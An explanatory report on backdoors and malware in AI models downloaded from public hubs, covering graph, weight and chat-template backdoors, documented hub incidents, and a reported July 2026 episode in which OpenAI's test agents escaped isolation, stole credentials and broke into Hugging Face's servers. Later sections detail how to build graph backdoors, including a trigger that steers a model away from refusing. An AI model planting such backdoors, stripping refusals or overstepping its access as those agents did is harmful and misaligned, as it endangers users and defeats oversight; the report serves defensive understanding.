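# Backdoors in Downloaded AI Models: File Integrity, Computational Graphs and the Risk to Agents

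## What is inside a pretrained model file?

A pretrained model is a neural network that someone else has already trained, usually at a cost its users could not have afforded. Developers download these models from public hubs, which are websites where anyone can publish a model. The largest hub is Hugging Face, run by a company of the same name. Developers use the models to build chatbots, image classifiers, search tools and, increasingly, agents, which are language models connected to software that carries out the actions they request.

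A pretrained model may be a single file or a folder of a dozen files. Nearly all of the data is weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A mid-sized language model has several billion of them. To run the model, a computer also needs the computational graph, which is the list of operations, and the connections between them, that turns the model's input into its output. Settings specify details such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. A language model also needs a tokenizer, which converts text into integers that each stand for a token (a word or a piece of one). It usually needs a chat template too, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Some models also include their own code, typically in Python.

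Few formats store all of these parts. The graph is often missing from the download, and whether it is included determines where one kind of attack can be hidden.

### A graph with three operations

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a file format that stores a model's computational graph and its weights. ONNX's introductory guide builds a tiny model from two operations, matrix multiplication (MatMul) and addition (Add). That example and a third operation, the conditional If, cover most of what a reader needs to know.

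A toy model might score loan applicants, for example. Its inputs are income and debt, both in thousands of dollars, and a true-or-false flag for whether the applicant is an adult. Its three weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 5.

1. MatMul multiplies income and debt by the first two weights and sums the results. For an income of 40 and a debt of 10, that gives 0.3 × 40 − 0.2 × 10 = 10.
2. Add adds the remaining weight, 5, which makes 15.
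3. If reads the flag. When the flag is true, it runs a branch that outputs the 15 as the score. When the flag is false, it runs a different branch, which outputs 0.

Each operation is a node in the graph, and nodes are connected by name. MatMul's result has a name, and Add has that name in its list of inputs. Each branch of the If is a small graph stored inside the If node, and it can use any result the main graph has already computed. ONNX's *If*, the reference page for the operation, requires the condition to be a single true-or-false value and both branches to have the same number of outputs.

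Now suppose someone edits the file, adding two nodes at the end and leaving the three weights unchanged. The first node is a comparison that outputs true when the debt is exactly 66.6. The second is another If, which outputs 100 when the comparison is true and the ordinary score otherwise. An adult with an income of 10 and a debt of 66.6 should score −5.32, but the edited model gives 100.

This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone planted on purpose and that appears only under a condition they chose. That condition is called the trigger, and in this case it is a debt of 66.6. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, defines a trigger as an input pattern or a "computational condition", so it does not have to be a secret phrase that somebody types.

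The toy example is a graph backdoor, which consists of added or rewired operations. Researchers also call this type an architectural backdoor. A weight backdoor is in the model's learned numbers, and an attacker plants it by training the model or editing the numbers directly. Childress and colleagues list poisoned training data as a separate type. This distinction matters less to someone who has downloaded a finished model, because poisoned data leaves its effect in the weights.

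### Formats with a graph and formats without

ONNX's specification describes a model as metadata attached to a graph "which contains all the executable elements". Any program that supports the graph's operations can run it without the code that built the model. SavedModel, a format from Google's machine-learning framework TensorFlow, works on the same principle. According to TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format*, a SavedModel holds "a complete TensorFlow program". It is a folder that stores the program in a file called saved_model.pb and the weights in a subfolder called variables.

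OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, also separates the graph from the weights, with the operations and connections in an .xml file and the weights in a .bin file. A person can open the .xml in a text editor and, at least for a small model, follow it. Core ML Tools' *Comparing ML Programs and Neural Networks* describes two model types for Apple's Core ML. The "neural network" type embeds the weights in the layers of a graph, while the "ML program" type stores them separately from a program of operations. PyTorch's *TorchScript* describes a saved program that loads in a process without Python. PyTorch has since deprecated TorchScript in favour of torch.export, which also produces a full graph that can be saved and run elsewhere.

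Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores much less. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file consists of eight bytes giving the length of the header, a header listing the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and then the raw numbers. It has no field for an operation. The settings come in a separate file, and the operations come from software that the user has already installed. In Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, each supported kind of model has a file called modeling.py that defines its layers and their mathematics. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that this code builds an empty model from the settings, and the library then loads the downloaded weights into it.

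GGUF, a single-file format common for compressed language models, stores more than safetensors does, but it doesn't store a computation graph either. According to *gguf.md*, the specification from the ggml software library that uses the format, a GGUF file holds the weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template, along with the name of an architecture, such as "llama". The runtime, the program that runs the model, matches that name to an implementation in its own code. The specification mentions a stored computation graph only as a "future extension". In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. They estimated that the format accounts for about 89.5% of the quantized models there, meaning models whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits to fit on smaller machines.

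So the rigged loan model could travel inside a downloaded ONNX, SavedModel, Core ML, OpenVINO or TorchScript file, but not inside a safetensors or GGUF file, which has nowhere to store the extra If operation. To get a graph backdoor into a GGUF deployment, an attacker would have to tamper with the runtime, which is a conventional software attack and requires different access. For ONNX, by contrast, *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025), a paper from the security company HiddenLayer, locates the weakness in the graph file and not in ONNX Runtime, the engine that executes it. Even a genuine, fully updated engine will execute the added operations, because they are valid.

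All of these formats carry weights, so all of them can carry a weight backdoor, and GGUF also carries a chat template. This is therefore not a ranking of formats from dangerous to safe.

Some Hugging Face repositories, however, ship their own Python code for the model, which users can load only by setting an option named trust_remote_code to true. Even if the weights are in a safetensors file, the publisher's code defines the graph, and the publisher could write a trigger as an ordinary "if" statement among a few hundred lines of Python. Hugging Face advises users to load such a model from one specific revision so that the code cannot change between downloads, but that revision could already contain malicious code.

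### From a conversation to one token

Every chat model just continues a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, even though it appears to take turns in a dialogue.

Suppose a user asks for the temperature in London. The application holds the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content. The chat template first joins these messages into one string, adding markers that show where each role's text begins and ends. Fogel and colleagues stress that this program runs on every call to the model, before the model processes anything. The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens and replaces each with its integer.

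The graph takes the integers as input and outputs logits. A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens means 100,000 logits at every step. To turn these into probabilities, the runtime raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. With three possible tokens and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The runtime then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

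Small changes to logits can have a large effect on token probabilities. In that example, adding 3 to the logit of 2 raises its token's probability from 11% to 72% and lowers that of the previously most likely token to 27%. A single Add node near the end of the graph could make this change.

Each new token depends on all the earlier ones. In the attention layers, where the model relates each token to the ones before it, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which stay the same for the rest of the generation. The runtime stores them in the key-value cache and reuses them at each step instead of recomputing them, so the model only has to process the newest token.

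ONNX defines a model for inference (running, as opposed to training) as a stateless function, which means that, apart from random-number generation, its output depends only on its current input. The graph therefore has to output the cache on each run and take it back as an input on the next, which makes the cache visible in ONNX. Apart from the text itself, the cache is the only memory such a graph has between tokens. An operation that detects a trigger at one step could leave a mark in the cache, and operations at later steps could check for it.

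### From text to an action

A tool call is structured text in which a model names a tool and its arguments, for other software to execute. Hugging Face's *Tool use* describes tools as functions that the user supplies. The model gets its information about them from descriptions that the chat template writes into the prompt.

Google's *Llamada a función con Gemma 4*, a guide to tool calling with Gemma 4, gives a complete example. The system part of the prompt declares a tool called get_current_temperature, with a short description and one required argument, a location string. The user's question about London follows. The model then generates a marker that opens a tool call, the name of the tool, the argument "London" and a closing marker. These are ordinary tokens, chosen one at a time from logits, and no program has yet looked up a temperature.

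The software around the model does the rest:

1. It finds the call in the output and extracts the tool's name and arguments. For some models a library has a parser for this; for others, Hugging Face notes, developers have to translate the output string themselves.
2. It finds the function with that name and runs it with "London" as the location.
3. It appends the call and the function's result to the conversation.
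4. The template runs again over the longer conversation, and the model generates an answer with the temperature in it.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same loop from the model's side, where the tool's output is the next tokens in the sequence.

The same mechanism applies beyond the thermometer example. The function could send an email, run a shell command or transfer money, and the program that runs it would still receive only a name and some arguments. If a tampered model file changes the recipient in an otherwise correct email call, the call is still well formed and the parser accepts it. The text of the call doesn't show whether the weights, the graph or the template caused the change. The agent's developer has to add any check that happens before the call runs.

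### Three ways a file can do harm

A malicious model file can run code when someone loads it. PyTorch weights traditionally came in pickle, a Python format that can execute arbitrary instructions when a program reads it, and some repositories also include custom Python that is meant to run. Malicious code delivered this way is ordinary malware that runs with the permissions of the process that opened the file, even if no one ever uses the model. The Safetensors format was designed to prevent this, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code.

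A bad file can also contain a hidden computation, in the form of a graph backdoor or a weight backdoor. The runtime performs only the model's arithmetic and starts no foreign program, so the harm comes entirely through the output. That harm can be a wrong label from an image classifier, or any action that an agent's tools permit.

An attacker can also hide instructions in the file's chat template and leave the weights and the graph exactly as the original developer released them. The model follows these instructions, but the user never sees them. Fogel and colleagues built such an attack by adding fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds.

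A defence against one of these can leave the others untouched. For example, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running GGUF models, once let a malicious template execute code on the user's machine (CVE-2024-34359). Developers can fix that by running the template engine in a sandbox. But Fogel and colleagues point out that a fully patched system will still pass hidden instructions to the model, because their attack uses only the standard features that any template engine has to support.

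## Why is a model from a public hub hard to trust?

People who download a model from a hub often get a file made by someone other than its original developer. Fogel and colleagues note that companies typically publish their models at full precision and largely leave the community to make the quantized GGUF files that people run. Other people fine-tune, combine, convert and re-upload models under their own accounts. Anyone who can publish on the hub can do the same.

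### From the developer to the user

Suppose a company publishes a general language model, and a clinic wants a version that handles medical notes and fits on a laptop. The clinic may well find one on a hub, but several people may have changed the model since the company released it.

| Who | What they normally do | What a dishonest one could change |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Trains the model and publishes it | Everything, including the training data |
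| Fine-tuner | Trains the model further on new examples, such as medical notes | The weights |
| Adapter or merge author | Publishes a small set of extra weights to load on top of a model, or combines the weights of several models | The weights |
| Quantizer | Rounds the weights to fewer bits and packs them into a GGUF file | The weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template |
| Converter | Exports the model to another format, such as ONNX | The weights and the computational graph |
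| Re-uploader | Copies finished files to another account | Any file, and they could add new ones |
| Hub | Stores the files and sends them to users | Any file it stores |

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) gives a similar list and adds the people who maintain software packages and configure agents. The original developer is not the only party that could plant a backdoor, but he argues that it has unusually broad power to do so because it controls the training, the testing and the records of where the model came from.

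Quantizers can hide a change especially easily because legitimate quantization alters nearly every weight. A GGUF file they produce can't match the original byte for byte, so a difference between the two isn't evidence of tampering. The chat template is even easier to change. In the attack that Fogel and colleagues describe, the attacker extracts the template from a GGUF file with standard open-source tools, replaces it and publishes the result, without needing access to the training process or the victim's computer.

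In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. The repositories contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates, about one for every 57 repositories, so most publishers must be reusing a template that appears elsewhere. The count doesn't separate the original developers' files from those made by third parties. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, holding 2.56 petabytes, on 26 November 2026. That is about a quarter more repositories than in April, if the two counts used the same method.

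A small team could read 3,130 templates, though nobody could examine 2.56 petabytes of weights by hand. But Fogel and colleagues found that no independent check of templates existed, and that hubs treated them as inert settings rather than programs.

### Popular models and familiar names

Users who can't check a file tend to rely on its reputation. Fogel and colleagues describe high download counts as an informal signal of safety, but an attacker can fake that signal. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter became the top trending model on Hugging Face. Its page copied, almost word for word, the description of Privacy Filter, a real model that OpenAI had released. In *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), HiddenLayer reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and judges that someone almost certainly inflated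 these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a surname and three digits.

The impostor's page differed from OpenAI's in one place, where it told users to run a script. The script ran decoy code with fake training output, then called a function whose name suggested it verified a checksum. The function actually fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole browser logins, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the command was stored on an outside site, the attacker could replace it without changing the repository.

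HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script. Their names imitated those of well-known models, and one was called DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it, but look-alikes kept appearing. In October the security company Pluto Security found many fakes that ran a cryptocurrency miner, according to a Russian security news site (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). One of the most popular of these contained no neural network.

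An account with a company's exact name can also mislead people. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* reproduces a case from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A researcher registered an unverified organization account on Hugging Face under a company's name. Employees found the account, assumed it was official, joined it and uploaded private models. As the account's owner, the researcher could read and overwrite those models. An attacker in that position could have put a backdoor into a model that the company's own staff had made and trusted.

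Someone else can also take over a model's name. Software usually fetches a model by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes or renames the account, and the hub lets someone else register the old name, the newcomer can create a model under the same full name. An application that requests the latest version under that name will then download the newcomer's files, with no change to its code and perhaps no warning. Specifying an exact revision in the code is safer, because the newcomer's repository wouldn't contain that revision and the download should fail.

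### Programs that run when a model loads

The fake Privacy Filter needed its victims to run a script. Some malicious models only need the victim to load them.

A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. One of these instructions calls a function with arguments from the file. In a legitimate file, the function might rebuild a block of weights. But an object's `__reduce__` method specifies which function will rebuild it, and an attacker can write this method to specify a function that runs a shell command. Python then calls that function while loading the file, before the model has received any input.

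JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes a PyTorch model called baller423/goober2 that the company found on Hugging Face. JFrog sells software for managing and securing code packages, and it scans new models on the site several times a day. The model used `__reduce__` to open a reverse shell, meaning that the victim's computer connected to an outside server and waited for commands. JFrog suspected that researchers had made this model and a near-identical one, because the server's address belonged to a South Korean research network and the second model's page warned people not to download it. JFrog then set up an isolated computer with fake secrets and connected it to the attacker's server, but the connection ended after a day without any commands.

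JFrog points out that, like pickle files, models made with TensorFlow's Keras library can execute code if they contain a "Lambda" layer. Hugging Face's Transformers library avoids this by loading only the weights from such models, but a user who opens the same file with Keras is still exposed.

A repository's custom Python code is a more direct route of attack. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which JFrog found in November 2026. Its settings file pointed the library to the attacker's Python files for the model's definition. Anyone who loaded the model with trust_remote_code set to true would run a program that stole credentials before the library had read any weights. An AI agent had built the model, and 14 seconds after the upload the program ran on the agent's own machine and published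 the agent's keys. JFrog found no sign of any other victim.

Leaving trust_remote_code off should block this route, but the software that enforces the setting can have flaws. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images. Each let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the safeguard. Less than two months earlier, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported another flaw that let malicious models run code.

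Safetensors removes the pickle problem, but only for the weights file. The same repository can still include a malicious script or custom Python code. Converting old models to safetensors is also risky, because a program that opens a pickle file in the ordinary way will run any code in the file. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that HiddenLayer demonstrated a way to compromise safetensors, starting with a malicious PyTorch model.

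### What hub scanners look for

JFrog reported in 2024 that Hugging Face scanned uploaded files for known malware, dangerous instructions in pickle files, and passwords and keys published by accident. At the time, Hugging Face labeled a model "unsafe" if it failed the pickle scan, but users could still download it.

A scanner can look through a pickle file for dangerous function calls without executing it, but these calls are hard to catch because Python offers many ways to run a command. JFrog's researchers uploaded a test model that used runpy, a standard Python module for running other Python code, and the model's page showed no warning.

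Scanners also miss attacks that don't involve an unsafe file format. Fogel and colleagues uploaded models with poisoned chat templates to Hugging Face, and all of them passed every automated scan. To catch the hidden instructions, a scanner would have to work out what the text was meant to make the model do. The agent behind the fake Llama model returned under a new account name five hours after its first upload, with a model that had no weights. ThreatRoundup reports that this cruder upload drew no warning from the scanners. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories the same day.

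The lack of a warning is weak evidence that a model is safe. It mostly shows that the scanners found no known malware and no function calls they flag as dangerous. A graph or weight backdoor would not trigger either check because it consists of ordinary arithmetic.

### How many malicious models are there?

In a 2024 post, JFrog counted about 100 models on Hugging Face with "real, harmful payloads". *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch and the rest used Keras. The figure of 100 probably overstates the number of attacks. JFrog said in the same post that most "malicious" payloads came from researchers or bug bounty hunters, and one of these payloads only opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog later told Ars Technica that 10 of the models were "truly malicious", according to an Ars article reposted by TNN Support as *Hugging Face, the GitHub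 of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*.

Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a later JFrog count of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million, or fewer than one in 2,500. If the proportion of harmless demonstrations was similar to that in the earlier count, far fewer than 400 would be real attacks.

The largest scan looked at all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. It found five malicious models, all in GGUF format, as Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported. The main attack involved two of them, from an account called Mir2k, and had two stages:

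1. On 22 and 24 November the account uploaded two "uncensored" models. Each had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program attached after the last block of weights, where the software that runs GGUF models never looks. The program would let an attacker control the computer remotely, but at this point nothing started it.
2. On 26 November the account changed the chat template. The model now began every reply with a command that would unpack the program and run it.

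A user who read the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the three other models, from a second account, targeted coding agents. When the user typed "What is", the template instructed any agent with shell access to download and run a script.

People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, but not every download made someone a victim, contrary to Düzgün's title. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that activated it. From then on, a person or an agent still had to run the command. Hugging Face has since disabled the models, but Faisal found a copy of one still available on Ollama, another service that distributes models.

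These counts can't show whether the problem is growing, because they are based on different methods and definitions of "malicious". They also mostly measure attacks that run code on the user's machine, which is what JFrog looked for and what the five GGUF models were built to do. They therefore don't indicate how many models contain a hidden computation in their weights or graph. HiddenLayer has found some suspicious graphs on hubs, but finding them takes a different kind of inspection.

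### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In all these cases, the hub correctly delivered what someone had uploaded. Users also depend on nobody breaking into the hub and replacing its files. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an AI agent to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual safety filters to measure their full abilities. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. They had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's package store, and used it to get online. They then guessed that Hugging Face might host material about the benchmark.

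Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity by agents, and that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the main steps of the attack on Hugging Face:

1. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that their accounts could write to the hub, and shared the credentials with other agents on an improvised message board.
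2. On 11 July an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. When one of the company's servers processed it, the server opened its own local files and returned their contents, which included credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems.
3. Later that day, agents hid a command in a dataset's metadata, in an expression written in the template language Jinja2. Hugging Face's server evaluated the expression outside a sandbox and ran the command.
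4. Over the next two days the agents ran code on 41 servers that process datasets. They gained full control of at least one machine and administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

Most chat templates are also written in Jinja2, and the flaw in llama-cpp-python involved the same mistake of evaluating someone else's template without a sandbox. This time, Hugging Face made the mistake. It had to process strangers' files to display them, so its servers faced the same risk as its users.

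Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the breach three days later, before it knew who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that run on the hub). It also reported that its own published packages and container images were "verified clean".

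Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. According to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected to the benchmark, and the attack affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze) reports that the agents obtained permission to change the company's source code, but that a review found no unauthorized changes and the published packages and images matched their expected digests.

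OpenAI's August report, however, says that on 13 July the agents modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, proposed the change for merging and triggered the repository's automated tests. The change never became part of a release. The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face's review was about changes that remained in the code, but "no unauthorized changes" doesn't mean that the agents never wrote anything.

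The evidence is strongest for Hugging Face's own software, since the company knew what the digests should be and compared them. For the public models, the company made only the weaker claim of "no evidence" in its first announcement. The strength of that claim depends on how complete the evidence was. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, but only those it could recover. The agents had also disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach makes a similar point about the company's other findings, noting that data could have been taken even if the logs the company reviewed show no bulk copying.

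No outside investigator seems to have settled the matter. Hugging Face worked with forensic specialists, but the findings come from its own report. The research organization METR published a separate investigation in August, conducted with a Redwood Research staff member. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that about 700 agents took part in the attack, but it examines why and how they did so, and checking the hub's files was outside its scope.

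The agents had no use for a backdoor, which is a good reason to think that the models are intact. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that a Hugging Face engineer told Fortune that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, they used an option that only simulates the result. But since the agents weren't trying to alter models, and apparently didn't alter any, we still don't know whether Hugging Face would have stopped or noticed an intruder with the same access who was trying to.

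The 14 exposed credentials are arguably more worrying for someone choosing a model. An attacker who had a credential with write access could replace the model files in that user's account through the normal upload process, without breaking into Hugging Face. The hub would record the change as an ordinary update by the account's owner and send the new file to everyone who requested the latest version.

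## How is a backdoor built into a computational graph?

Someone who can replace a model file that stores a computational graph can plant a backdoor by adding a few operations to the graph, without training anything or changing the weights. In the loan model, for example, the added operations give a score of 100 when the debt is exactly 66.6. Researchers have built similar backdoors into image classifiers, chatbots and image generators. The triggers and effects vary, but the added operations always check for the trigger and change the output when it is present.

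### A detector and a path to the output

A backdoor needs one part to detect the trigger and another to change the output when the trigger is present. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) calls the first part a trigger detector and describes the second as a function that merges the detector's signal into the rest of the network. In the loan model, the comparison with 66.6 is the detector, and it changes the score through the If node that outputs 100.

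Often the path adds something to numbers that the model has already computed. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, write this as:

h′ = h + s·T(x)

Here x is the model's input, and h is the list of numbers the model has computed at some point on the way to its output. The detector's result, T(x), is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The attacker chooses s, a list of the same length as h, and stores it in the file. The rest of the model then uses h′ instead of h.

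Suppose h is (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) and s is (0, 3, −1). With the trigger, h′ is (0.5, 1.8, 1.0), and the later layers turn these numbers into a different output. Without the trigger, the graph multiplies every number in s by 0, adds three zeros to h and passes on (0.5, −1.2, 2.0). The later layers are unchanged and receive the original numbers, so their output must match the clean model's. A tester could therefore try a million inputs without the trigger and find no difference between the two models' outputs.

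The loan model's path replaces the score instead of adding to it, but the same switch can express that:

score′ = (1 − T)·score + T·100

When T is 0, this leaves the ordinary score, and when T is 1, it leaves 100.

To check the T = 0 case, Langford and colleagues trained clean and backdoored versions of an image classifier with the same random seed, on data that didn't contain the trigger. The resulting weights were identical to the last bit. They did this for twelve backdoor designs, all of which worked every time the trigger was present.

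The argument depends on T being exactly 0, but some detectors give a small positive number for ordinary inputs. When Langford and colleagues used a detector that was off by 0.1 on average, one design cut the classifier's accuracy from 93.0% to 90.8%, though two others had almost no effect. The trigger can also appear by chance in an ordinary input and set off the planted behaviour. The extra operations take time even when they change nothing. Eleven of the twelve designs made the classifier between 3.5% and 8% slower, and the other made it more than a hundred times slower.

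The slow one shows why the choice of path matters. Langford and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- A separate path carries the detector's signal around the model's normal computation and rejoins it later. This is the simplest kind, and the signal arrives intact.
- A shared path sends the signal through the model's own layers, mixed in with the data. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker has to make the altered data look to those layers like a real example of that answer. The very slow design was of this kind.
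- An interleaved path leaves and rejoins the normal computation several times, with a partial detector at each point. Childress and colleagues point out that no single piece of such a backdoor needs to look malicious.

### The checkerboard detector

A detector can consist of quite simple arithmetic. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, built one for image classifiers, with a 3×3 checkerboard of black and white pixels in the corner of the image as the trigger. They wanted it to keep working even if the user retrained the model from scratch, so they couldn't use any learned numbers in the detector. It also had to read the original image, because nobody can predict what an unknown set of weights will do to a checkerboard. They therefore added a connection that runs from the image straight to a layer near the end of the network, where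 the detector computes:

A = avg[(e^(β·img) − δ)^α] × avg[(e^(−β·img) − δ)^α]

In this formula, img is the value of a pixel, from −1 for black to 1 for white, and avg is the average over a 3×3 patch. The other three symbols are constants that the attacker can tune. The first factor is large if the patch contains white pixels, and the second is large if it contains black ones.

With β = δ = 1 and α = 10, a checkerboard of five white and four black pixels works out as follows:

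1. In the first factor, each white pixel contributes (e − 1)^10, or 1.718^10, which is about 224.4. Each black pixel contributes (e^−1 − 1)^10, or (−0.632)^10, which is about 0.01.
2. The average over the nine pixels is (5 × 224.4 + 4 × 0.01) / 9, or about 124.6.
3. The second factor reverses the sign of every pixel, so now the black ones contribute 224.4 each. The average is (4 × 224.4 + 5 × 0.01) / 9, or about 99.7.
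4. The product of the two averages is about 12,400.

For an all-white patch, the first average is 224.4 but the second is only about 0.01, and the product is about 2.3. An all-black patch gives the same result, and a mid-grey one gives exactly 0. (As printed, the formula could also mean averaging first and raising to the power of 10 afterwards. But then the checkerboard would score about 0.000003, far below the white patch, so the power has to come first.)

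The graph takes the largest scores from each region of the image and adds them to the values in the late layer. A score in the thousands overwhelms the layer's original values, while a score of 2 changes them much less.

The high power makes the detector very sensitive to contrast. If the pixels of the checkerboard are 0.8 and −0.8 instead of 1 and −1, the score drops from 12,400 to about 14. But the arrangement of the pixels hardly affects the score. A sharp edge, with six pure white pixels next to three pure black ones, scores about 11,200. So the detector responds to pure white close to pure black, which a checkerboard reliably contains but an ordinary photo contains only occasionally.

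Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested the backdoor on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories. Without the checkerboard, the backdoored model's accuracy was 80.2%, against 81.4% for a clean model. With it, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 10.0%, the level of random guessing, while the clean model's fell only to 77.8%. These figures are for the best of 50 training runs, on the reasonable assumption that an attacker would also pick the best one.

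With this first design, the attacker could make the model fail but couldn't choose which wrong answer it gave, because the effect of swamping a layer depends on weights the attacker doesn't know. Langford and colleagues add that the detector's faint responses to ordinary images lowered accuracy unless the backdoor was present during training. That would make the design poorly suited to someone who wants to tamper with a finished model and upload it again.

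Building the detector out of logic gates removes these limits. Logic gates can express any yes-or-no condition on the input and give exactly 0 or 1. An attacker can then add the backdoor after training and choose both the trigger and the wrong answer.

### Triggers that nobody has to plant

In October 2024, HiddenLayer published demonstrations on finished models in ONNX format. In one, the detector checks an image for pure red pixels. If it finds any, the path adds a constant to the classifier's final scores so that "tench", a kind of fish, scores highest. The company tested 11 photos with and without a small red square in the corner. The altered model labelled all the plain photos correctly but labelled all 11 with the square as a tench, including photos of a German shepherd and a parachute. The original model labelled all 22 correctly.

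The detector can check the model's output instead of its input. In another demonstration, the path replaces the label "German shepherd" with "Pomeranian". HiddenLayer did something similar with YOLO, a model that finds objects in video. When the altered version detects a person and a cup in the same scene, it drops the person from its results. Someone could trigger this backdoor by carrying a mug past a camera.

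A handful of images can show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would be triggered by accident. A photo of a bright red car could easily contain a pure red pixel, and many people carry cups with no intention of triggering a backdoor.

### Keeping a backdoor active while a model writes

Miah and Bi (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, extended architectural backdoors to language models with a module that detects a trigger and then injects noise. The noise can ruin the model's answer, but an attacker can't use it to choose a specific answer.

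Forcing a model to output a whole chosen sentence is harder than forcing one label. A language model runs its graph again for every token, and after the first run the input typically no longer contains the trigger phrase. The backdoor therefore has to carry T = 1 forward in the key-value cache.

HiddenLayer showed how this works with Phi-3 mini, a small language model from Microsoft. The trigger was the word "ShadowLogic", which is also the company's name for the technique. The added operations did three things:

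1. On the first run, they compared the tokens of the prompt with those of the trigger.
2. If the trigger was there, they wrote a marker into the cache, including a number that kept track of the next token to output.
3. On each run, if they found either the trigger or the marker, they replaced the model's logits with ones that selected the next token of the attacker's text.

The model then wrote "Model has been jailbroken, will now follow all instructions." This was only fixed text, and the backdoor hadn't made the model any more likely to follow instructions.

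In their 2025 paper, Schulz and colleagues kept the trigger word and the cache marker but used the path to change whether the model refused requests. They relied on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a chat model's tendency to refuse depends largely on a single direction in its internal values. Moving the values one way along that direction makes the model refuse, and moving them the other way makes it comply.

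To find the direction, Schulz and colleagues wrote 100 harmful requests that the models clearly refused, and had GPT-4o write 100 harmless ones that the models answered. They ran both sets through each model and averaged each set's internal values at every layer. They chose the layer where the two averages were furthest apart and stored the difference in the graph as a constant.

When a prompt begins with the trigger, the altered graph blanks out the trigger so that later layers never process it. It also leaves the marker in the cache and shifts the values in each layer away from refusal. To make this shift, the graph multiplies the layer's values by the stored constant and subtracts the result, so the size of the shift varies with those values, unlike the fixed shift in h + s·T(x). As in that formula, the original values pass through when neither the trigger nor the marker is present.

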